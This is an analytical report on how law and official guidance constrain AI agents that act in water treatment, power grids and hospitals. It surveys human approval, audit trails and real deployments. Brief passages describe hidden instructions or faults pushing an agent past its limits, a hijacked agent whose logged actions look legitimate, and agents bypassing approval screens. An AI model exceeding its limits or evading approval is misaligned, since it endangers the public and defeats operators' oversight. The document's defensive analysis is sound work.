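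Most disputes will probably be about whether a less burdensome measure would do. The burden includes money, staff time, delays and any new danger that the control brings. Giving the agent less authority also counts as an alternative measure. For example, a water works that lets its agent only recommend doses does not need limits on the doses the agent can set. Whether a control is required therefore depends on how much authority the operator gives the agent. When two measures would work equally well, the operator needs one of them but may choose which. Deciding whether a less burdensome measure would do also requires evidence of how well each measure works.

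Some duties imply more controls than others. Section 1433 requires a US water utility to assess its automated systems and plan for emergencies, so the utility must include the dosing agent in its next assessment. Section 1433 doesn't require a separate network for the agent, because the utility can comply by recording the weakness and planning for its consequences. NIS2 requires measures that actually manage the risk, so it supports a much stronger case that a particular control is required. Few controls can be inferred from the CIP standards, because auditors hold a company to the text and NERC acknowledges that anything beyond the explicit requirements is at the company's discretion. Implied requirements for the grid are more likely to come from the broader operating standards, such as the duty to act to keep the transmission system reliable.

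### An easy case: the hospital agent's account

Suppose the hospital agent signs in to the records system with a ward manager's account. HIPAA requires the hospital to give each user a unique name or number, and to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", which leaves it unclear whether software counts, and so whether the agent needs its own account.

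The agent opens patient records, so the duty covers the system. If the agent renews the wrong prescription, the log will attribute the renewal to the ward manager, and the hospital may question the wrong person while the agent repeats the mistake. ASD's ACSC describes a similar problem: an intruder takes over a purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted account made every change.

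Creating a separate account takes an administrator a few minutes. The hospital could try to work out who did what from the vendor's records instead, but that would take more work and might fail. A separate account is therefore an implied requirement. A lawyer who reads "entity" to include software might call it an express requirement, but the hospital has to create the account either way.

### A doubtful case: approval for every change of dose

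Does NIS2 require a plant operator to approve each change that the Hamburg dosing agent makes within its limits?

NIS2 covers the systems that the utility uses to provide its service, and a chlorine dose that is too low after a storm is a foreseeable danger. But there are other ways to prevent it. Engineers could program the pump's controller to reject low targets when the water gets colder or cloudier. They could also install a second chlorine analyser that raises an alarm when its reading differs from the first one's. Both measures work at any hour, and neither relies on the attention of a plant operator who has already accepted two hundred small changes that week.

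Human approval has some advantages over these measures. A programmed rule covers only the conditions its engineers thought of, whereas an experienced plant operator might remember that the last delivery of chlorine solution was weaker than usual. Some old controllers also can't run the extra logic.

NIS2 probably does not require human approval for every change if the controller can enforce suitable limits. But the utility cannot reasonably rely on the agent to stay within its own limits, because the fault or hidden instruction that produces a bad dose could also make the agent exceed them. NIS2 therefore requires a safeguard outside the agent that will stop a dangerous dose. If the controller can't provide one, the remaining options are human approval of each change or an agent that only recommends changes.

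Competent engineers could disagree about this case, so a regulator who had to decide would look for an outside opinion, most obviously in official guidance.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025 covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents in operational technology (OT). The agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation. The guidance is relevant to hospitals as well as utilities, and John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association, recommends it for AI in energy control, ventilation, alarms and door access. It does not cover prescriptions or beds.

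CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. It also says operators should limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI systems may respond too slowly. CISA accepts that AI may update control logic in some cases, but advises adding points where a person can intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

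Whether the dosing agent breaches this advice depends on what counts as a safety decision. CISA uses "safety" to mean physical safety, and its examples of OT that can harm people include systems that deliver chemical agents. Choosing a chlorine dose therefore looks like a safety decision. The utility could reply that its engineers made the safety decision when they set the limits, and that the agent only looks for the most economical dose within them. That is a good reply if every dose within the limits is safe in all conditions, but not if the limits are fixed and a storm is on the way.

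According to its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary, imposes no requirements and does not override existing obligations, so an operator can't cite it as an excuse for breaking a rule. CISA gives the example of audit trails, which are protected records from which someone else can reconstruct what an agent did. Regulations may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions even though one may be difficult to produce.

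### Guidance on AI agents

On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency announced the Australian-led guidance on AI agents (NSA, 2026). The guidance is intended partly for operators of critical infrastructure, but it mainly concerns agents in IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for governing AI in operational technology (OT).

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend stricter limits. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for a simpler solution first, which might be to stop a task that has little value.

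None of the three hypothetical agents clearly stays within these limits. The hospital agent reads sensitive patient records and renews prescriptions. The dosing agent controls part of the water treatment process. The outage agent comes closest to complying because a planner accepts every calendar entry, but a mistake in its draft switching steps could kill someone.

The same agencies also advise human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They presumably expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk tasks, since this advice would otherwise be unnecessary. They ask each organisation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no threshold for "low-risk". A hospital could reasonably argue that assigning an ordinary bed is low-risk, because staff can usually reverse it within the hour, but it would have more trouble arguing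 the same for a prescription.

The document is not binding, although the agencies describe strong governance, monitoring and human oversight as "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". A disclaimer at the end presents the material as general information, not legal advice, and NSA only encourages organisations to adopt the measures. NIST, CISA and NSA later set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, in October 2026, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

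### How voluntary guidance can bind in practice

Ignoring all this advice is not in itself illegal. But other rules and agreements refer to what a competent operator would do, and official guidance is an easy way to find that out.

In NIS2, the phrase "state of the art" can turn a general duty into a required control. Article 21 requires operators to take account of the state of the art, any relevant European and international standards, and the cost of implementing measures. The directive does not define the phrase, but German lawyers have used their own version for decades. In a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's constitutional court placed the state of the art ahead of generally accepted practice but behind the latest science. On that reading, a regulator can expect a control that most utilities have not yet adopted.

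Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, helped write the December guidance. It also supervises operators under the German law that implements NIS2, so the Hamburg utility can expect its regulator to have the advice in mind. The guidance on agents may carry less weight in Germany, because it comes from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The state of the art is also unsettled. CISA points out that current international AI standards mostly suit IT systems rather than OT.

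HIPAA's equivalent phrase is "reasonable and appropriate". A hospital deciding what is reasonable must consider its size and capabilities, its technical systems, the cost of each measure, and how likely and serious the risks are. Guidance on agents is useful evidence about the risks. Under a 2021 law, when HHS decides on penalties and audits, it must consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. Having them can benefit the organisation, and HHS may not increase a fine because they were missing. The law clearly covers NIST's cybersecurity framework, but it is less clear whether it covers the joint guidance on agents.

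NERC's auditors can find a violation only of a binding standard, but they give deference to implementation guidance that NERC has endorsed, which gives worked examples of how to comply. NERC's other publications have less weight. Its November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, for example, created no obligations and is now mostly of historical interest, since it appeared before utilities had much experience with agents.

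NERC's later work has not added rules for agents. When it began reviewing the CIP standards, it listed AI among the technologies to consider. It surveyed the industry in July 2025 and received 88 responses. In the resulting ranking, which Buchanan presented in July 2026, attacks on AI tools came 18th of 21 risks, well behind supply chains and ransomware. The ranking gives little information about agents that make mistakes without being attacked. NERC plans new guidance on subjects such as remote access, incident response and cloud services, but Buchanan's list includes none specifically on AI.

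The regional bodies that audit grid companies have started to give informal advice on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the Texas body, Dziho (2026) recommended fitting AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks and having people review its recommendations. This advice is not binding, but auditors will probably ask a Texas utility who reviews its agent's recommendations if the utility cannot show this.

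Voluntary guidance can also be an early sign of binding rules. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes a non-binding guideline on large electricity users. The law firm takes the guideline as a hint that NERC may eventually require some of these users to register, which would bring them under its rules.

Contracts can require a control more directly. If a hospital's contract requires its vendor to follow the joint guidance on agents, the vendor has a legal duty to do so, although only to the hospital. CISA encourages operators to negotiate contracts under which vendors disclose the AI in their products, and to keep control over when AI features are switched on or off. Insurance contracts can have a similar effect. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control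 Services, for overstating its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An operator could lose its policy in the same way if it falsely tells its insurer that a person approves every action by its agent.

Finally, people who suffer harm may sue for negligence, and a court will ask what a reasonable operator would have done. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The crews would have received a warning if they had had radios, but most tug companies did not supply them. The court still found the tugs' owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A utility therefore cannot rely on the defence that no other utility restricts its AI agents.

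The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. A precaution is due if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a second chlorine analyser would cost an Ohio utility $5,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a harmful dose from 1% to 0.5%. If the harm would cost $3 million, the analyser prevents an expected loss of $15,000 a year, and the utility should buy it. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities precisely for an agent, so lawyers would argue from guidance and expert witnesses. The joint guidance would make it hard for the utility to plead ignorance, especially as law firms such as Reed Smith have summarised the advice on agents for clients as best practice, but it would not settle the case.

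### When an operator chooses differently

There is a good argument against giving guidance too much weight. The agencies wrote it for thousands of organisations and have never seen the plant in question. They also labelled it voluntary, so if regulators treat it as compulsory, operators face new duties that never went out for public comment. In 2023, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa made much the same objection to the EPA's water cybersecurity memorandum.

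Courts may also refuse to read a rule as requiring more than its text says. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million HIPAA penalty against MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost patient data on an unencrypted laptop and two USB drives. The rule called for a mechanism to encrypt data. The hospital had one, although staff had not used it on those devices, and the court declined to read the rule as a duty to encrypt everything. A hospital could make the same argument if a regulator claimed that a general duty to control access required a particular way of restricting agents.

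An operator may therefore depart from guidance, much as HIPAA lets a hospital depart from the rule's own "addressable" specifications. In practice, an operator that departs from guidance will have to explain why after an incident, and will have a harder time than one that followed it. The explanation is far more convincing if the operator wrote it before the incident.

For the Hamburg agent, a good record would include the advice the utility decided not to follow, which was to limit active control without a human in the loop. It would also include the limits the controller enforces, the results of tests on data from past storms, the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, and a date for reviewing the decision, with an earlier review if the vendor replaces the model. Noting that plant operators were too busy to approve changes would not be enough, since the utility could have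 limited the agent to recommending doses or not used it at all. However thorough the record, an operator must still meet any express requirement unless the rule itself allows exceptions.

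## Early deployments in energy, water and health

Most operators appear to be following the advice to start with low-risk tasks. In public accounts from 2025 and 2026, AI at power companies, water utilities and hospitals mostly finds documents, makes forecasts or drafts text for a person to check. A few systems set chemical doses or renew prescriptions without a person approving each action.

A vendor's press release is good evidence that an operator agreed to try a product, but not that the product works. Operators' own figures are more useful, especially the few that include a comparison group. Success in a pilot may not carry over to routine use, because staff tend to watch a new tool more closely than a familiar one.

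### Grid operators

The closest real counterpart to the hypothetical outage agent is Genie, which the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) began piloting in 2025. CAISO runs most of California's high-voltage grid, and its staff have to review many outage reports, which mix tables and free text, often under time pressure. Genie's maker, OATI, already supplied CAISO's outage management software.

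Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes Genie as a suite of agents, each responsible for one part of the work. One agent extracts keywords from reports that engineers would otherwise read. Stewart and colleagues add that Genie matches outages with maps, grid readings and weather data, and presents the results in ordinary language. OATI says the agents also validate outage records and draft reports, and that the system runs in OATI's private data centres. Based on these descriptions, Genie is at the "recommend" level at most, since people still decide on the outages. The hypothetical outage agent, which acts after approval, has slightly more authority.

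CAISO and OATI planned to test each agent separately, then in parallel, and then add them to the outage software step by step. Separate tests make it easier to find the source of an error, but an agent that passes its own test may still fail when it receives another agent's mistake. For example, if the keyword agent misses a note that a repair affects two lines, the agent that drafts the report may describe the outage as harmless. The later tests are therefore at least as important as the first.

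The American Public Power Association reported that CAISO would evaluate how well Genie analysed varied data and operating procedures. In July 2025, Energy Central reported that a full rollout could follow by the end of that year if Genie meaningfully reduced review times without sacrificing reliability. That condition is sensible, but it is not evidence that Genie has met it. The claim that CAISO would be the first US grid operator to use agentic AI in operations comes from OATI, Genie's vendor.

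ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has been more cautious, and in August 2025 it listed only two machine-learning tools in use. One forecasts how full batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other flags unusual market prices. ERCOT considered language models promising as support tools under expert oversight, but noted that they lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. The aLLarMa alarm tool is also at an early stage. EPRI's online demonstration covers a single substation, and EPRI presents the tool partly as a way to train new control-room operators.

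The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA on studies of how new power stations would affect the grid. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the Southwest Power Pool hopes to cut that by up to 80%, to roughly four or five months. It planned to begin pilots in the winter of 2025–26 and to keep the conventional process available for comparison. Few of the other projects have built in a similar check.

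### Document search and automatic switching

At Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) uses a language-model tool called Neutron Enterprise to search technical documents. The vendor, Atomic Canyon, installed it on computers at the site, which keeps sensitive documents off outside servers. The tool is read-only and has no connection to the reactor's controls, but it also summarises the records it finds, and a wrong summary of a maintenance procedure could still cause trouble if an engineer relied on it without opening the original. PG&E has estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for information. The tool could save at most that much time, which is less than two working days a year for each of the more than one thousand employees.

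Engineers who look after Southern California Edison's telecommunications network can ask a similar chatbot, Orca, about devices, faults and trends. Stewart and colleagues credit Orca with faster responses but give no figure, and their source is the contractor that worked on the project.

Entergy Louisiana may have given AI much more authority. Stewart and colleagues cite its system as a successful example of closed-loop optimisation, in which software acts on its own results. The system uses smart-meter data to predict when local transformers will fail, so the company can replace them before they do. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes "by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems".

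This does not show how much the AI does. Utilities have used conventional automatic switches to route power around faults for years, and the AI may only predict which transformers need attention. The numbers are also ambiguous. They average about 90 minutes per outage, which is plausible if "outage minutes" means the length of each outage. But utilities often count minutes for every affected customer, and in that case the 536 outages would have been tiny. The figures come from the trade press, and there is no comparison with similar districts that lack the system.

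Utilities in California and elsewhere use cameras, sensors and AI to detect wildfire danger near power lines. Stewart and colleagues write that such a system can trigger a line's disconnection, but they don't name any utility that allows this without a person's approval.

### New York's audit of utilities

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with accepted AI governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and identify the type of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI.

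*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls this an audit, although the September order only opened the inquiry. The commission had not yet received the inventories, so its warning rests on general concerns and known uses. It worried that AI systems can invent facts, suffer cyberattacks or configuration errors, and fail when conditions change ("functional brittleness"). It said these risks could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, also said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers.

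The uses reported so far are modest, and none is described as involving an agent that operates equipment. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) also mentions outage modelling.

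A utility can become dependent on a read-only AI tool, which has no authority to act, if enough people stop practising the work it replaces. Stewart and colleagues note that a utility that lost its AI tool for locating faults could probably do the work by hand, whereas losing the whole outage management system could leave customers without power for longer. They also warn that once AI has taken over a task, staff may lose the skills to do it or to recognise a bad decision.

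The inventories may not show how many agents can act, because the commission's definition of AI covers a load forecast as well as an agent with access to a breaker. It defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives, a definition that also appears in US federal law. Identifying the type of model helps only a little, because a generative model might only draft emails while a classical one might open switches. The order also leaves out New York City's own water supply, which the commission does not regulate.

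### Ranking uses by consequence

Stewart and colleagues ranked uses of AI on the grid by what could happen if an attacker or a fault corrupted the system. For each use, they considered ten kinds of attack, such as feeding the model false readings or tampering with its training data. Their criteria included safety, the size and length of outages, effects on equipment, privacy and cost. For some uses, they also applied these criteria to rank the consequences of managing without AI.

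| Use | Example of what could go wrong | Consequence if the AI is corrupted | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | False temperature readings lead staff to skip a repair | Lowest | Low |
| Checking grid models against shared data | Mislabelled data lead staff to accept a wrong model | Moderate | Not given |
| Locating faults | Electrical noise hides the true location and delays repairs | Moderate to high | High |
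| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data cause part of the grid to disconnect | Highest | Moderate |

On this ranking, autonomous control has the weakest case for early adoption, because corruption would do the most damage while managing without AI has only moderate consequences. The case for AI that locates faults is stronger, because without it repairs may take longer during a big storm and a fallen line may stay undetected in dry grass. The ambiguity about Entergy matters because predicting transformer failures is at the bottom of the scale and switching power automatically is near the top.

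The Idaho researchers based these rankings on expert judgement rather than a count of real failures. They caution that the same use could rank as moderate in one company and high in another, depending on how staff rely on it. In predictive maintenance, for example, a false alarm wastes a crew's afternoon, but a missed warning on a large transformer could cause a long outage if the company has stopped inspecting it by other means.

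The paper gives little evidence that anyone has put the highest-ranked use into practice. Its one commercial example of autonomous control is GridAware, which Tapestry markets mainly as a tool for inspecting poles and other equipment from photographs.

### Water utilities

There is less public evidence for water, but it includes a clear case of AI controlling a treatment process. K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, routinely uses machine learning at its Hwaseong treatment plant to set chemical doses and run pumps, while plant operators supervise. In the terms used for the hypothetical agents, the Hwaseong system is acting within limits. K-water has been extending the approach to its other plants.

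K-water reports that the plant now uses less electricity and fewer chemicals, but its own figures do not separate the effect of the AI from that of new sensors and other improvements made at the same time. Results from storms and sensor failures would be better evidence of safety than average savings, because a system could save chemicals on almost every day of the year and still choose a dangerous dose on one.

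The Hwaseong system differs from the AI agents that the joint guidance warns about. It is a specialised model that reads measurements and sets a limited number of values. It reads no free text, so hidden instructions are not a risk, but faulty sensors and unfamiliar water still are. Its record therefore offers some support for automatic dosing within limits, but very little for using a language-model agent to do the same job.

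Automatic control of water systems was common before the current generation of AI. For more than a decade, South Bend, Indiana, has used sensors and automated valves to direct flows through its sewers during storms. The city credits the system with reducing sewage overflows by more than 70%. Flows change too quickly for a person to approve each valve adjustment, so the software acts without approval. This can be reasonable if the software has a narrow task and engineers know how it will behave.

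Language models at water companies appear to have less authority. In February 2025 Veolia, a French company that runs water and waste services, announced a partnership with the AI developer Mistral to let staff ask questions about plant data in ordinary language. The announcement described this read-only use as an aim and included no measured results.

Charlotte Water, which serves more than a million people in North Carolina, has drawn up a framework for its use of AI. The framework can help the utility decide what to allow, but it does not show that an agent sets doses or runs pumps there. No US utility has publicly described a language-model agent with the dosing agent's authority in enough detail to judge it. Some utilities may have such an agent without having said so, since the risk assessments that US law requires stay in their own files.

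### Hospitals and clinics

Healthcare has better data, mainly because hospitals publish studies. The most common use is a "scribe" that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician edits and signs the note, so the software only recommends.

Tierney and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 2.5 million visits at The Permanente Medical Group in northern California, where over 7,000 doctors had used AI scribes. They estimated that the tools saved about 15,800 hours of documentation in a little over a year, or about 22 seconds per visit. Many doctors also said they could pay more attention to their patients. Doctors chose whether to use the tool, so those who expected to benefit may have used it most.

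The time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients are less clear. At UC San Diego Health, Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies that were about 18% longer, but did not reply any faster. The extra reading time may mean that doctors were checking the drafts properly, as the hospital wanted.

In 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in England began testing a tool that extracts diagnoses and test results from a patient's records and drafts the discharge summary. A clinician checks the draft before it goes out. The government announced the pilot as a way to free beds sooner, but had no results to report at the time.

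Some agents speak to patients directly. WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania hospital group, has used Ana, an agent from Hippocratic AI, to phone patients overdue for bowel cancer screening. Ana speaks English and Spanish and can offer a home test. Nobody approves each sentence before the patient hears it, so Ana acts on its own within limits. It does not diagnose or prescribe.

WellSpan and Hippocratic AI reported in 2025 that 18% of Spanish-speaking patients accepted a test after a call from Ana, a bilingual AI agent, compared with 7% of English speakers. The result suggests that a bilingual agent can reach people hospitals often miss. It does not show that Ana works better than bilingual staff, because Ana called both groups.

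#### Prescription renewals in Utah

The clearest case of an agent making a treatment decision is in Utah. In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month trial in which the telehealth company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial could go ahead without a doctor approving every renewal because Utah's AI office can temporarily relax state rules for a company that agrees to certain safeguards.

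The patient first confirms that they are in Utah. The software checks the existing prescription and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, much as a clinician would. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injections and controlled substances, including opioids. The software cannot start a patient on a new drug.

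Doctors review the agent's first 250 renewals in each drug class before they reach the pharmacy. After that, the agent can renew drugs in that class on its own. Among the four degrees of authority, it moves from acting after approval to acting within limits as evidence accumulates.

The 250-case threshold provides useful but limited evidence. If doctors find no errors in 250 cases, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2% (by a standard rule of thumb, three divided by 250), or 120 errors in 10,000 later renewals. Most might be harmless, such as an unnecessary refill, but 250 cases are too few to rule out a rare, dangerous drug interaction. The estimate also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the model does not change.

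Doctronic has supported its approach with a comparison in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, and agreement with a doctor is an imperfect test because the doctor may be wrong. Utah said it would study safety, cost and whether patients take their medicine more regularly. Those results will be more relevant than the company's figure.

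Doctronic is also not a hospital, so Medicare's emergency planning conditions for hospitals do not apply to it. A hospital that wanted to copy the trial would have to meet those conditions as well as Utah's, and decide who would renew prescriptions if the agent stopped working.

### How often AI acts without approval

The table below covers the cases with the clearest accounts of what the software does. It also includes Entergy, though the account of what its software does is unclear.

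| Operator | Task | Degree of authority | Stage | Result, and who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO | Process outage reports | Recommend | Pilot in 2025 | Target only; vendor and trade press |
| PG&E | Search nuclear plant documents | Read only | In use | Hours spent searching, not hours saved; operator |
| Entergy Louisiana | Predict transformer failures, perhaps reroute power | Unclear | In use | 536 outages prevented; trade press |
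| K-water | Set chemical doses and run pumps | Act within limits | Routine | Lower chemical and electricity use; operator |
| The Permanente Medical Group | Draft clinical notes | Recommend | Routine | About 15,800 hours saved; operator's study |
| UC San Diego Health | Draft replies to patients | Recommend | Early use | No faster replies; operator's study |
| WellSpan Health | Telephone patients about screening | Act within limits | In use | 7–18% accepted a test; operator and vendor |
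| Doctronic | Renew prescriptions | Act after approval, then within limits | State trial | 99.2% agreement on a different task; vendor |

Of these eight, only K-water clearly lets AI act on physical equipment without approval of each action, though Entergy may do so too. None of the language-model agents has clear authority over OT. Doctronic's is the only one with clear authority over treatment, and it can make treatment decisions on its own once it has passed the review stage. WellSpan's agent talks to patients unsupervised but does not change their treatment.

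This count does not show how common such agents are. Operators and vendors choose which projects to publicise, and they have more reason to announce a success than a tool they switched off. Grid companies also keep details of their control systems confidential for security reasons. Some operators may not know whether they use such agents, because AI can come built into a device or be added by a software update. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done.

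The evidence is weakest for agents with modest authority, such as one that can reschedule a maintenance crew or change a work order. Press releases and clinical studies rarely cover these tasks, but a mistake could leave a substation without a needed repair. An inventory like New York's could fill much of this gap if it recorded what each system can change and whether a named person has to approve the change first.

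## Human approval

When an agent needs a named person's approval before it acts, the operator usually wants a qualified person to make the important decisions and somebody to catch the agent's mistakes. Licensing and operating rules often require qualified people to make those decisions. It is much less certain that the approver will catch the mistakes, because people who check an AI system's work can miss a large share of its errors.

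### Approval, veto and review

Suppose the dosing agent proposes a higher chlorine target at two in the morning. If the utility requires approval, the target does not change until a plant operator accepts the proposal. With live supervision, a plant operator watches the agent and can veto the change, but it goes ahead if nobody objects. With review afterwards, the agent makes the change and someone looks at it later that morning. ASD's ACSC lists all three as separate control points and recommends placing them throughout an agent's work.

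Prior approval, supervision and later review differ most when nobody is paying attention. An agent that needs approval will wait, which is safe if the current water treatment dose is adequate but dangerous if a storm has just made it inadequate. A supervised agent will carry on unless someone intervenes. Later review comes too late if people have already drunk badly dosed water, so it mainly suits actions that staff can easily reverse.

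The software also has to enforce the approval. If the agent holds a login that can change the dose at any time, a fault or an intruder can bypass the approval screen. Each approval should cover one specific action for a limited time. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on that decision after circumstances have changed. A check by a second AI model does not count as human approval. The agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderate-stakes actions, but they want a person to also approve high-stakes ones.

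### Decisions that the law reserves for qualified people

Cybersecurity duties rarely specify who must approve an agent's actions. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, lists the CIP standards that matter most for AI, which cover access, suppliers, information protection, incidents and configuration changes. CIP-010 covers approval of changes to the software, such as a new version of the model, but not of the outages or switching steps that the software proposes. NIS2 and the HIPAA Security Rule do not mention approval of an agent's actions either, though the EU's AI Act has separate provisions on human oversight. The requirement for a human decision comes mainly from older rules about who may run a grid, treat water or prescribe a drug.

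#### The grid

The main rule for the grid is NERC's staffing standard PER-003, *Operating Personnel Credentials*. Under it, people without a certificate may do reliability-related work at a real-time position only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed there, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work.

Software cannot earn a certificate, so a transmission company would be wise to treat an agent as a tool of the certified operator on duty. The operator need not approve every action. For decades, automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds under the supervision of certified operators. PER-003 therefore implies that a qualified person must have authority over the agent, but it leaves the company some choice between approval and supervision. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard, PER-005, also requires companies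 to list their real-time reliability-related tasks and build their training on the list, so anyone who approves an agent's proposals for one of these tasks should know how to do that task.

PER-003 does not cover power stations. According to Dahlgren of the plant-services company NAES, PER-006 requires training for staff who control a generator in real time, but no NERC certificate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for nuclear plants are much stricter. Only a licensed operator may work a reactor's controls, and staff may use other equipment that affects the reactor's power only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. This is probably the closest US energy law comes to expressly requiring human approval.

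Worker safety law matters more for the outage agent's switching steps. Under US federal rules on power-line work, a crew asks a "system operator" to de-energize a line and waits for that operator's clearance before starting. The rules define a system operator as a qualified employee, so an agent cannot give the clearance. In the EU, a 2017 regulation requires each transmission company to train and certify the staff in charge of real-time operation.

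#### Water treatment

American states license the people who run water systems, following guidelines that the EPA published in 1999. Anyone who makes process-control decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health must hold a certificate. A certified operator must also be available on every shift, on site or within reach. A state that does not follow the guidelines can lose 20% of its federal grant for drinking-water loans.

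The guidelines do not mention software that chooses a dose. A conventional controller that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow is equipment, and the certified operator is responsible for it. An agent that adjusts the dose within limits the operator sets looks much the same. But an agent that set its own limits would make the kind of decision that states reserve for certified people.

#### Prescriptions and beds

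The law is clearest for prescriptions. Under US federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and state law determines who qualifies. For opioids and other controlled drugs, the practitioner must personally sign any electronic prescription using two proofs of identity. Medicare requires a practitioner to sign hospital drug orders, but hospitals may use standing orders that their medical staff have approved in advance. EU medicines law likewise defines prescriptions as issued by a qualified professional.

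In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. The bill would be unnecessary if software could already prescribe. Utah likewise had to relax its rules for Doctronic's trial.

This is a problem for the hospital agent, which renews listed drugs without approval. Many hospitals let nurses or pharmacists renew drugs under written protocols, but those protocols delegate the task to licensed people. In most states the hospital would probably need either a waiver like Utah's or a clinician's approval for every renewal. No comparable rule covers the choice of bed. Medicare makes a registered nurse responsible for assigning each patient's nursing care but leaves bed assignment to the hospital.

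#### Grades for the three agents

| Agent's action | Grade of human approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an outage in the calendar | Recommended, if another check finds conflicts; otherwise implied | The company must coordinate outages, but it can choose how |
| Draft switching steps | Express for the crew's clearance; implied for each step | Worker safety rules; PER-003 |
| Change the chlorine target within limits | Recommended, if the pump's controller enforces safe limits | Certified staff remain responsible for the equipment |
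| Go outside the limits or change them | Implied | State licensing in the US; NIS2 in Hamburg |
| Assign a bed | Recommended for unusual cases | No licensing rule; staff can usually reverse it |
| Renew a prescription | Express in most US states | Drug and licensing law |

### Choosing which actions need approval

Where the law leaves a choice, ASD's ACSC advises that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent making that decision could mistake a dangerous action for a routine one and take it without approval.

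Once an organisation has classified its agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, the agencies want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person reviews it. The agent should also stop and ask when it is uncertain, and it should be designed so that it cannot move from a low-risk task to a riskier one on its own.

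The outage agent's actions are harder to classify than bed assignments or prescriptions, because the harm may come from a combination of them, such as taking two lines out of service in the same week. A planner who sees only one entry at a time could approve both. The approval screen should show which other lines will be out, and the company should classify the combined outage as high-impact even if neither repair is high-impact alone.

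### How often people catch an AI system's mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of an approval step. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

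Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

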